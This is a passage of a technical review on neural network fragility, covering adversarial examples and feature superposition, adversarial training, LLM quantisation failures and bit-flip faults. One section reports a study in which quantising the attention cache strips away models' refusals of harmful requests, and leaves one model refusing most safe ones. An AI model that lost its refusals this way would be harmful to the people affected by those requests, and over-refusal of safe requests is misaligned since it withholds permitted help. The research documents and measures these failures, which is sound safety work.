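The problem here is that feature directions overlap, not that features share neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference. Two features can use the same two neurons, with one raising both equally and the other raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount. Their directions are then at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other.

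The clearest evidence comes from an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. That answer can be recomputed after an attack, so it is clear whether the network is wrong. When the network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there were classes, its representations of the classes overlapped. Attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from these overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each size of change produced no adversarial examples.

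This setting also offers a possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in the training data were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network succeeded on another. When the classes tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

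The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. The team inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how attacks shifted the scores of classes that were neither the original nor the target. When the layer had two numbers, the overlaps between class directions predicted these shifts well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network's accuracy was only 59%. When it had ten numbers, one for each class, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stronger weight decay, a common method that keeps weights small during training, also concentrated the network's activity in fewer directions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

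Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that overlap between features may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers, they varied how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more overlap and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training the same networks on attacks reduced the overlap, which suggests that overlap and vulnerability affect each other.

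Gorton and Lewis had to measure overlap in ResNet-18 indirectly, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. It rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less overlap. Multi-step attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as ordinary images did. But activity that varies in fewer directions would be easier to rebuild even if nothing in it overlapped. Shi and colleagues also warn about sparse autoencoders themselves, because those whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well on several tests as fully trained ones. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change the overlap in a real network to see whether robustness followed.

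Features don't have to overlap for a network to be fragile, as Stevinson and colleagues state explicitly. The linear classifier that told threes from sevens had only one output, so there was nothing for it to overlap with, yet it was fragile. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of numbers available to represent ten classes, and their robust accuracy is still zero. Features may overlap in the earlier layers of these networks, but nobody has shown that the attacks exploit that overlap.

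### Training on attacks

The most successful defence does not depend on knowing which explanation is right. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two parts, one inside the other:

minimise over w: the average over training images of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; w), y) ].

The inner part looks for the change δ within the size limit that most increases the loss on image x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss on the changed images. In practice, training runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images, updates the weights using the changed images, and repeats with new attacks as the network changes. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Sharpness-aware minimisation applies a similar method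 to the weights, but with a single attack step.

The method helps a great deal, but it gives no guarantee because the inner search may miss the worst change. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack. The table gives the leaderboard's results for CIFAR-10 when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the leaderboard's entries in July 2026.

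| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best at the end of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 22 percentage points from 2017 to 2020 and has risen by 9 since then. None of the 98 networks in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 group dates from after 2024. On ImageNet, the usual limit on input changes is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, and the 30 networks in Bunzel's ImageNet group averaged 46.7% robust accuracy. Amini and colleagues, who produced the best CIFAR-10 network, reported about 62% on ImageNet in 2024.

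Part of the progress came from more training images. In 2020, one team's large network reached a robust accuracy of 80.5% on CIFAR-10 with extra images and 74.5% without them, for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. More recent networks train on millions of synthetic images from generative models. A theoretical result from 2018 helps explain why robust training needs so much data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with two normally distributed classes, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an ordinary one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

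### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network would have been, so Bunzel supplied the comparison for 186 of them. The best robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network.

This overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary network also has a better design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 they lost 17.5, but most of those comparisons were between similar designs. When only networks of the same design were compared, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0.

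Several of the explanations predict this loss of accuracy, so it does not show which of them is right. A network that gives up faint but useful patterns loses information, and one that keeps its features from overlapping can represent fewer of them. If robust learning needs more examples, a network trained on the same number will do worse. The loss would count against only the simplest version of the bug account, in which an attack exploits errors that serve no purpose and that training could remove without reducing accuracy.

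### How far scaling might go

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas for how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. Their best network reached about 74%. The formulas predict that accuracy will rise slowly from there and level off near 90%, and they judged it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scale alone.

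They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because some of the changes had left the original subject unclear. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and changing pixel values by up to 8/255 is enough to obscure an image that was already ambiguous. The usual justification for a size limit, that changes within it cannot alter the right answer, therefore fails for some images, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. The best network's 75% is still below the 90% estimated for people because it misclassifies altered images that people can recognize.

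The prediction is an extrapolation from one dataset and one family of methods, and a new method could prove it wrong. Later results have so far fit it, with a gain of little more than one point.

### The same changes shown to people

Human vision is the best argument that high dimension does not make fragility unavoidable. Salvatore and colleagues assume that the changes that fool networks do not fool people, which is nearly right, although experiments have found that such changes have some influence on people.

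In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for a fraction of a second, after altering them to make several networks misclassify them. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong class too. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered so that networks would classify them differently, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither did. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel's brightness had changed by more than 2 of 256 levels.

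The effect on people is much smaller than the effect on networks. A forced choice between two pictures can reveal a slight preference in someone who would still name both correctly, whereas a change of similar size makes an ordinary network misidentify the picture with high confidence. The result still supports the account of Ilyas and colleagues over the idea that the changes are meaningless, because a pattern that shifts human judgement towards "cat" must have some connection to cats.

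The comparison is also not entirely fair, because an attacker can compute the gradient of a network but not that of a brain. The people in these experiments therefore faced attacks designed for networks. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, networks with differently arranged features resisted 95% of the attacks designed for one another but remained fully vulnerable to attacks designed for them. People may also have weaknesses that nobody knows how to search for, so these experiments set only a lower limit on how easily a small change can mislead them.

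### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most researchers expect that several causes operate together, but the explanations still predict different results when someone changes one factor and holds the rest fixed.

The best CIFAR-10 network resists the known attacks on three quarters of the images, even though the number of input dimensions has not changed. This casts doubt on the strongest geometric claim, that any accurate classifier of photographs must fail under tiny changes. More dimensions could still make robustness harder to achieve. One could test this by training networks on the same photographs at several resolutions and measuring the Euclidean length of the smallest successful attack. If dimension determines fragility, that length should stay roughly constant as resolution increases, while the length of the images grows.

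To test whether overlapping features are the main cause of adversarial examples, researchers still need to separate the features of a real classifier, without training it on attacks or reducing its accuracy, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis could not do this experiment. If overlap is the main cause, the classifier should become much more robust. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, its robustness should change little, because the photographs would still contain faint patterns that help to predict the class.

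Testing the misalignment account requires a similar intervention. A training method could penalise a network for giving confident answers to noise, which should shrink the regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. If robust accuracy near real photographs also rose, the dimension of those regions would look like a cause of adversarial examples. If the network only learned to reject noise and still mistook altered dogs for cats, the dimension would be a symptom.

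## What happens when numbers are stored in fewer bits

Quantisation is a convenient way to test whether networks fail gradually, because engineers can reduce precision in known steps and test the model after each one. Rounding changes nearly every weight by a limited amount, so its effect is more like random noise than like flipping an exponent bit. Even so, many researchers describe a sudden failure, because language models usually work well with 4 bits per weight and hardly at all with 2. What this shows about neural networks depends on how much damage each lost bit does, how engineers round the weights and how testers score the result.

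### The size of a rounding error

Rounding moves a number to the nearest point on a grid. If the points are a distance D apart, the error e lies between −D/2 and D/2, and on a fine grid every value in that range is about equally likely. The average squared error, or error power, is then

(1/D) ∫ e² de = D²/12,

where the integral runs from −D/2 to D/2.

A b-bit grid has 2^b points, with 2^b − 1 steps between them. Going from 4 bits to 2 over the same range reduces the number of steps from 15 to 3, so each step becomes five times as long and the error power becomes 25 times as large. The figures in the table are for normally distributed weights and a grid that extends three standard deviations either side of zero.

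| Bits | Steps | Error power relative to 4 bits | Error power as a share of the weights' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.003 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 33% |

The damage from removing one bit therefore depends on how many bits are left. Going from 4 bits to 3 adds about 5 percentage points of error power, and going from 3 to 2 adds 27. Even if a model's performance declined steadily with error power, it would seem to drop suddenly between 3 and 2 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the error power by 289, a far larger factor than going from 4 to 2, but usually does little harm because the error is still small compared with the weights.

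The weights in a group share one scale factor, so an outlier widens the gap between representable values for all of them. Smaller groups confine this effect to fewer weights but take more memory. A 16-bit scale factor adds an eighth of a bit per weight in groups of 128 and half a bit in groups of 32. Two models described as "2-bit" can therefore differ noticeably in size.

The simplest way to quantise a finished network is to round each weight to the nearest grid point. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, runs sample texts through the network and chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. AWQ rescales the weights to reduce the effect of outliers, and SpQR stores the most sensitive weights in more bits. None of these methods retrains the network.

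Low-precision training rounds the weights while the network is learning. The program usually keeps a precise copy of each weight and rounds it before every calculation. It updates the precise copy with a gradient calculated as if there were no rounding. Training can then find weights that work well after rounding, whereas rounding a finished network introduces errors that its weights were not trained to handle. Attackers use the same way of calculating gradients against defences that round pixels.

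### The fall from 3 bits to 2

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) measured the fall on 67 tasks that required a model to call weather tools, most of them with requests in Polish. Two of the three models came from the Bielik family. The developers of the smaller one, which has 7 billion weights, pruned an 11-billion-weight model and retrained the result to imitate the original. The third model, PLLuM, has 8 billion weights and comes from a different family. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed.

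| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 80.6 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| Bielik 7B | 44.8 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| PLLuM 8B | 19.4 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |

All three models failed when precision dropped from 3 to 2 bits, but in different ways. In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, the larger Bielik answered immediately without calling a tool. Nearly all of these answers contained an invented temperature or forecast, or a false statement that an alert had been sent. Half of the 37 reused an example sentence about the weather in Kraków from the instructions. The smaller Bielik typically took four steps before failing. PLLuM made the same kinds of mistakes as at higher precision, but more often.

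The scoring also affected the number of bits at which performance seemed to collapse. An early version of the test had correct answers such as 7.76, so a model that reasonably rounded an intermediate result failed. On that version, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits. When Prejzner chose numbers that rounding could not affect, it collapsed between 3 and 2 bits instead.

The study is small, and a task counts as passed only if every required step is right, which can make a gradual decline look sudden. PLLuM's collapse was a drop from 15 passed tasks to one, but the larger Bielik's drop from 48 to three is too large to be chance.

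### Whether 2 bits cause a different kind of failure

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, argue that 4-bit and 2-bit models fail through different mechanisms. They quantized models using GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, then asked them to complete factual statements such as "The capital of [country] is". When the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B got a fact wrong, the right answer had usually dropped only a few places, staying among the five highest-scoring tokens. At 2 bits, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this collapse, because rank can reveal a near miss.

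Converting each layer's activity into token scores, as if that layer were the last, showed where the models lost the right answer. In the 4-bit model, the right answer gained probability in the middle and later layers, though less than in the 16-bit model, and other tokens overtook it near the end. In the 2-bit model, the right answer never gained noticeable probability.

They also copied internal activity from the 16-bit model into the quantised ones, a technique called activation patching. In the 4-bit model, replacing the early-layer activity at the last token of the subject's name restored much of the right answer's probability, so the later layers could still use correct information. The same replacement had almost no effect in the 2-bit model.

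The 4-bit failures were also easier to repair than the 2-bit ones. Keeping the first two of Llama's 32 layers at 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, recovered 68% of the facts that the 4-bit version had lost. Amplifying the scores from the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75%. At 2 bits, keeping some layers at higher precision didn't help, and neither did a more advanced method that adds a small correction to each layer. The comparison makes the 4-bit repairs look somewhat better than they are, because the team tested them on facts that the 4-bit version had often missed narrowly. A slight gain in precision could be enough to recover those facts.

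The evidence that 2-bit rounding disrupts processing from the earliest layers is strong, but the evidence for a sharp boundary between two mechanisms is weaker. Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first few layers of Llama to 2 bits and kept the rest at 16. On facts that both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions answered correctly, accuracy fell steeply but in steps, to 65% after rounding one layer, 42% after two, 25% after three, 11% after four and 2.5% after six. Rounding only the weights that determine which tokens attend to which, in every layer, still left 49% of the facts correct, even among those that the 4-bit version had missed.

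One of their internal measures can also change without any jump. Llama's layers contain gates, units that switch others on or off depending largely on the sign of a weighted sum. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these sums had the wrong sign. If the error is independent of the correct sum, is r times as large, and both are normally distributed, the sign is wrong with probability

arctan(r)/π.

The probability rises smoothly, from about 10% when r is 0.32 to 30% when r is 1.4. The high figure at 2 bits suggests that the error has become larger than the correct value. This is only a rough guide, because the team found that 2-bit errors lay largely in the same directions as the correct activity. A model with slightly wrong values can therefore really differ from one with mostly wrong values, even if no separate mechanism takes over at a particular precision.

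### Why the same number of bits does different damage

The same research group compared 76 quantised versions of ten models from five families. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's accuracy above guessing survived quantisation:

retention = 100 × (quantised accuracy − guessing) / (original accuracy − guessing).

The table gives the average retention, in per cent, for five sizes of Qwen3 after quantisation with GPTQ.

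| Bits | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The smallest model loses 30 percentage points by 4 bits, another 40 by 3 and 24 more by 2, with no sudden drop at the last step. The largest loses 12 points by 3 bits and another 80 from 3 to 2. Larger models tolerate more rounding but fail more suddenly. Chen and colleagues similarly found that larger models had wider basins when random noise was added to their weights.

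Zhou and colleagues trace part of this difference to the way errors build up from layer to layer. If R is the accumulated error relative to the correct activity, then approximately

R (after a layer) = G × R (before it) + Q,

where Q is the error that the layer's own rounding adds and G is the factor by which the layer magnifies or shrinks the error it receives. Suppose that Q is the same in each of 30 layers. The final error is 30Q if G is 1, but about 164Q if G is 1.1 and about 10Q if G is 0.9. In the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3 models, G stayed above 1, while most middle layers of the larger ones passed the error on unchanged or slightly reduced. Larger models also tended to have smaller values of Q.

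The quantization method matters almost as much as size. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39% of its accuracy above guessing with each weight rounded to the nearest grid point, 68% with GPTQ, 73% with AWQ and 89% with SpQR. SpQR has an advantage because it stores some weights in more than 3 bits. The result also depended on the task. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the model kept 85% of this accuracy on commonsense questions but only about 60% on factual knowledge and reasoning.

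Rounding the weights introduces the same errors for every task, but their effect depends on the inputs that multiply them. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K produced activations that aligned more closely with these errors than activations from ordinary text did, so the rounding disturbed the network's computation more on those problems.

An earlier study by the group, *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), tested whether changing GPTQ's group size and number of sample texts could improve 2-bit models. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights collapsed at 2 bits whatever the settings. In models with at least 4 billion weights, a smaller group size and more sample texts improved recall of facts and the ability to apply knowledge, but not multi-step reasoning.

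They fitted a formula in which −ln(accuracy), with accuracy adjusted for guessing, grows as a power of the group size. The exponent was 0.073 across models at 3 bits and above, 0.117 at 3 bits alone and about 0.60 for factual recall at 2 bits. Reducing the groups from 128 weights to 32 would shrink −ln(accuracy) by 10% in the general fit and by 56% for factual recall at 2 bits. The 56% reduction would raise an adjusted accuracy of 5% to about 27%. With 16-bit scale factors, the smaller groups take three eighths of a bit more per weight.

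This result qualifies the claim in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that only retraining can repair a 2-bit model, because that study kept the group size at 128 weights. But the fitted formula only shows that accuracy depends on the settings, not that it comes close to the original model's. The three studies also share most of their authors and rely heavily on GPTQ, so they don't independently confirm one another.

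### Refusals lost when the attention cache is rounded

A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token so it does not have to compute them again. In long texts this attention cache can take up more memory than anything else, and many systems quantise it without quantising the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) counted the harmful requests that a model refused with a 16-bit cache but complied with after the cache was quantised.

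The models began to lose refusals at very different precisions. Qwen-2.5-7B started to lose them at 6 bits and had lost 90% at 4 bits, where Mistral-7B had lost 15%. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost less than 2% at 3 bits but 58% at 2 bits, and Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 92% at 2 bits. A precision that barely affects one model's refusals can therefore remove nearly all the refusals of another model of similar size.

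A model could lose refusals with little change in perplexity. At 4 bits, Mistral lost 15% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen's perplexity, by contrast, rose 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Xu and colleagues explain cases like Mistral's by the fact that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activity, while perplexity reflects all of them. Damage confined to those few directions could therefore change refusals a lot but ordinary text only slightly.

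Rounding can make a model refuse more safe requests as well as comply with more unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to distinguish the two. It complied with 55% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and it refused 85% of safe ones, up from 2%.

The outcome also depended on the format. One common 8-bit floating-point format has only two fraction bits, so a rounded number can be off by up to 12.5%. Storing Qwen's cache in this format eliminated 30% of its refusals. The loss was 7% with another 8-bit format, which has three fraction bits, and only 0.2% with a simulated, evenly spaced 8-bit grid.

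Outliers explain part of the variation between models. Each key or value vector consists of many numbers, called channels, and some channels vary far more than others. If a whole layer shares one scale factor, the widest channel sets the step for all of them. Suppose that refusal depends on channels with ranges R₁, R₂ and so on, and that the widest channel in the layer has range R. Giving each channel its own scale factor removes a share

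1 − average(Rᵢ²) / R²

of the error power in the channels that matter. If their ranges are a tenth of the widest, 99% of the error disappears. If they are themselves the widest channels, nothing is gained.

Giving Gemma's cache finer scale factors, one for every 64 channels, reduced its loss of refusals at 2 bits from 92% to 2.7% and increased cache memory by about 3%. The same change barely helped Qwen at 4 bits, but keeping the first two layers of its cache at 16 bits reduced the loss from 90% to 1.9%. In one test on LLaMA, smaller groups of channels increased the loss by nearly half. Gemma's result is some of the best evidence that an apparent sudden failure at low bit counts can come from the rounding method, because the weights and the number of bits per cached value stayed the same.

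### Answers that change while the score does not

Quantisation can change many of a model's answers without changing its overall accuracy. If it turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the score stays the same although a tenth of the answers have changed. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues (2024) called such changes "flips" and showed that they are common in compressed models whose accuracy is almost unchanged. They recommended reporting the number of flips alongside accuracy.

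In Prejzner's results, the smaller Bielik model passed 35 of 67 tasks at 5 bits and 34 at 4 bits. Although the total barely changed, 13 tasks had different results, with seven newly failed and six newly passed at 4 bits. Rounding may not have caused all of these changes, because the same model at the same precision sometimes responded differently when an identical prompt appeared twice in a run.

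Many answers can also flip from right to wrong at a precision that engineers consider safe. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* reports that the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B missed 27% of the 7,777 facts that the model recalled in 16 bits. The figure was about 12% for Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These percentages show what share of correct answers a user could lose, but they overstate the drop in accuracy because they leave out any facts that only the 4-bit version got right.

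Flips, or changed answers, appear before accuracy falls because small rounding errors change only answers that narrowly beat the alternatives. The original model was often unreliable on those questions, so the new answers may be better or worse, and the changes tend to cancel out. Larger errors also change answers that won by a wide margin. The original model got most of those right, so accuracy falls. Counting flips can therefore give an earlier warning than measuring accuracy.

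Flips that cancel out don't matter if a model only needs to be as good on average as before, but they do matter to someone who has tested particular answers or refusals and needs those to stay the same. Xu and colleagues' measure suits someone checking for such changes in refusals because it counts lost refusals without subtracting new ones.

### Networks trained to work with few bits

The strongest evidence against a general limit near 2 bits comes from networks trained with the rounding included. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained language models whose weights are −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale factor. Each of these ternary weights carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. They reported that a model with 3 billion ternary weights matched a 16-bit model of the same size in perplexity. The approach is already in practical use at 4 bits. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models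 in 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit floating-point format that it included in the later part of training.

Perplexity may not capture everything such models lose. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained small models on invented biographies so they could calculate how many bits of factual information each model learned per weight. The table compares versions of a model with about 25 million weights. The 16-bit version learned 1.72 bits per weight.

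| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding after training (GPTQ) | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-precision training, standard schedule | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Low-precision training, short final cooldown | 1.68 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Rounding after training caused a sharp drop between 8 and 4 bits, while the best training method gave a much more gradual decline over the same range. The ternary model still stored less than a quarter as much as the 16-bit model, so training doesn't eliminate the loss from low precision.

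GPTQ did far worse here at 4 bits than it does on ordinary language models, which typically retain more than 90% of their accuracy above guessing. A likely reason is that this model had little spare capacity. The biographies contained 2.25 bits of information per weight, more than even the 16-bit model could store, so the weights had little room for error. The connectionists' model of a rose and a steak also became less tolerant of errors when it had to store a second memory.

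The two training rows differ only in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The standard schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training, while the short cooldown keeps it high and lowers it only in the last tenth. Under the standard schedule, ternary models first learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them. To find the cause, Paudel and Sheshappanavar took two models from before the collapse and trained them further at various constant learning rates. All eight runs at rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed after 170 to 410 further passes through the data.

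The collapse involved only predictions of people's birth months, which the models never learned. In one run, the largest score the model gave any month rose from 431 to 11,879. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the month from the biographies or made it predictable from the first name. Lowering the output layer's learning rate also prevented it. One of three 16-bit models with 50 million weights had a similar collapse, so low precision seems to make the problem more likely but isn't its only cause.

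It is also unclear how much knowledge the models lost. The measure adds up the losses on all six facts about a person, so a very large loss on the birth month can cancel the credit for the other five. The models' other predictions hardly changed, and a different estimate of stored information showed no drop. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave the question open. Their experiment is good evidence that low-precision training can become unstable, but weaker evidence that models with ternary weights suddenly lose what they have learned. The models were also tiny by current standards, and ordinary text may not contain anything that behaves like the birth months.

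### The claimed limit at 1.58 bits

Zhang (2026) argues in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* that ternary weights are a theoretical limit for weight quantization. According to the main theorem, networks with more than one bit per weight can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough layers. With one bit per weight, where every weight is 0 or 1, there is at least one function that no network can approximate well.

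The proof uses a function that equals 1 when an input is 0, and equals 0 when that input is −1 or 1. A network with weights of 0 and 1 cannot reproduce this function because it can never subtract, so raising an input from 0 to 1 cannot lower its output. The limit therefore comes from the lack of negative weights, which a single bit can provide if it stands for −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1.

Zhang claims that the argument also covers weights of −1 and +1, but it assumes that a one-bit network returns 0 when its input is 0. That need not be true if units can add a constant. Let a = ReLU(1 + x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and consider the network

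ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − b − 1) − ReLU(b − a − 1)).

Every weight and constant in the network is −1 or +1, so each fits in one bit. The network returns 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is −1 or 1, as required at the three points the proof relies on. The theorem therefore does not establish 1.58 bits as a general limit.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would provide little evidence about the cliff, because it concerns what some network could represent with unlimited depth, not whether rounding a particular trained network gives a good result. The half of the theorem showing that suitable 2-bit networks exist for any continuous function is, if anything, evidence against a limit at 2 bits.

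### Whether the cliff comes from the network, the method or the measure

The sharp drop in performance at low bit counts is real, but the way it is measured makes it look steeper. Counting in bits hides how much more error the last reduction adds than earlier ones, and all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the drop. Still, when the right answer falls to a rank in the thousands, the model is failing on any reasonable measure.

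The rounding method has the greatest influence on the precision at which performance drops sharply. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals with a 2-bit cache once small groups of channels had their own scale factors. The models trained on biographies declined gradually when their training accounted for low precision, while rounding after training erased everything at the same precisions. The sharp drop at 2 bits therefore comes mostly from rounding a finished network to values its training didn't account for, and is not a general limit on networks with 2-bit weights.

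Networks differ in how much error they can tolerate before they fail. As bits are removed, small models get worse early and gradually, while large models keep working at fewer bits and then fail when one more is removed. Spare capacity and weaker amplification of error between layers both help to explain this, but neither predicts exactly when a given model will fail.

An experiment with smaller steps in precision could show whether a second mechanism takes over. Researchers could round a growing share of one model's weights to 2 bits and leave the rest at 4, so that the error power rises gradually instead of jumping 25-fold. At each step they could record the probability of the right answer and the share of gates with the wrong sign. If both changed smoothly, the cliff would mainly reflect the large gap between the precisions that people usually test. If both jumped at the same level of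 error, and did so again with a different rounding method, the network itself would be failing abruptly.

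## What randomly flipped bits do to a network

Random flips test Dijkstra's argument about heavy bits more directly than quantisation does, because a flipped bit changes only one number but may change it enormously. High-energy particles, ageing circuits and low supply voltages can also flip bits in real chips.

### What one flip does to one number

The table extends the earlier example of a BF16 weight of 0.5 to all 16 of its bits.

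| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| One of the six middle exponent bits | between about 3 × 10^−20 and 0.125 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| One of the seven fraction bits | between about 0.504 and 0.75 |

Of the 16 possible bit flips, only flipping the top exponent bit makes the weight huge. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all trained weights, and changing it to 1 usually multiplies the number by 2^128. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid value. Flipping a middle exponent bit of 0.5 shrinks the weight towards zero, which does about as much harm as pruning that weight.

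In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small number by only 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. FP32 has as many exponent bits as BF16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the dangerous top exponent bit.

INT8 has no exponent. In the usual encoding, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit changes the integer by 128, for example from 64 to −64, which is only twice the change from flipping the next bit. A single flip therefore changes a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale factor.

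Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the expected damage to a weighted sum of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on when every bit of its B-bit integer weights flips with a small probability p. The expected squared error is about

p · (4^B − 1)/3 · (x₁² + x₂² + …).

With eight bits, the middle factor is 21,845, and the top bit contributes three quarters of it. With four bits, the factor is only 85, but the expected damage is almost the same, because the formula measures errors in grid steps and a four-bit grid over the same range has steps 16 times as long. The advantage of integers over floating-point numbers, at any bit width, is that they limit the largest error.

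### How researchers inject faults

Researchers study the effect of bit flips on a network by flipping bits on purpose and comparing the result with an undamaged run. They can flip bits in the stored weights, in the activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) or in the registers that hold numbers while a processor carries out an instruction. Some studies flip each bit with a fixed probability, called the bit error rate, and others flip a set number of bits per run.

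After a bit flips, a run can end with the correct output, a crash, or a wrong output with no warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The possible outcomes depend partly on where the flip occurs. A flip in a weight or an activation changes a number in the calculation, whereas a flip in a register can also corrupt a memory address and crash the program.

The number of runs matters because serious failures may be rare. If none of 500 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

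### Bit errors in image and speech classifiers

Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, flipped random bits in the weights of five image classifiers and one speech classifier, at bit error rates from one in a billion to one in ten. The weights were in fixed point, which, like integers, has evenly spaced values and a limited range. They checked the method by comparing their simulation of one small network with a real chip running at low voltage, and the results differed by 12% on average.

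In every network, accuracy stayed the same up to some bit error rate, then usually declined gradually, and finally dropped steeply. VGG16 began to lose accuracy above a rate of 4 × 10^−9, while a small network that reads handwritten digits did so only above 6 × 10^−6, a rate 1,500 times as high. Most of this gap comes from the difference in size. VGG16's 135 million weights contain about 2.2 billion bits, so its limit corresponds to about nine flips. The small network's limit corresponds to about 58, even though its flips were spread over far fewer weights.

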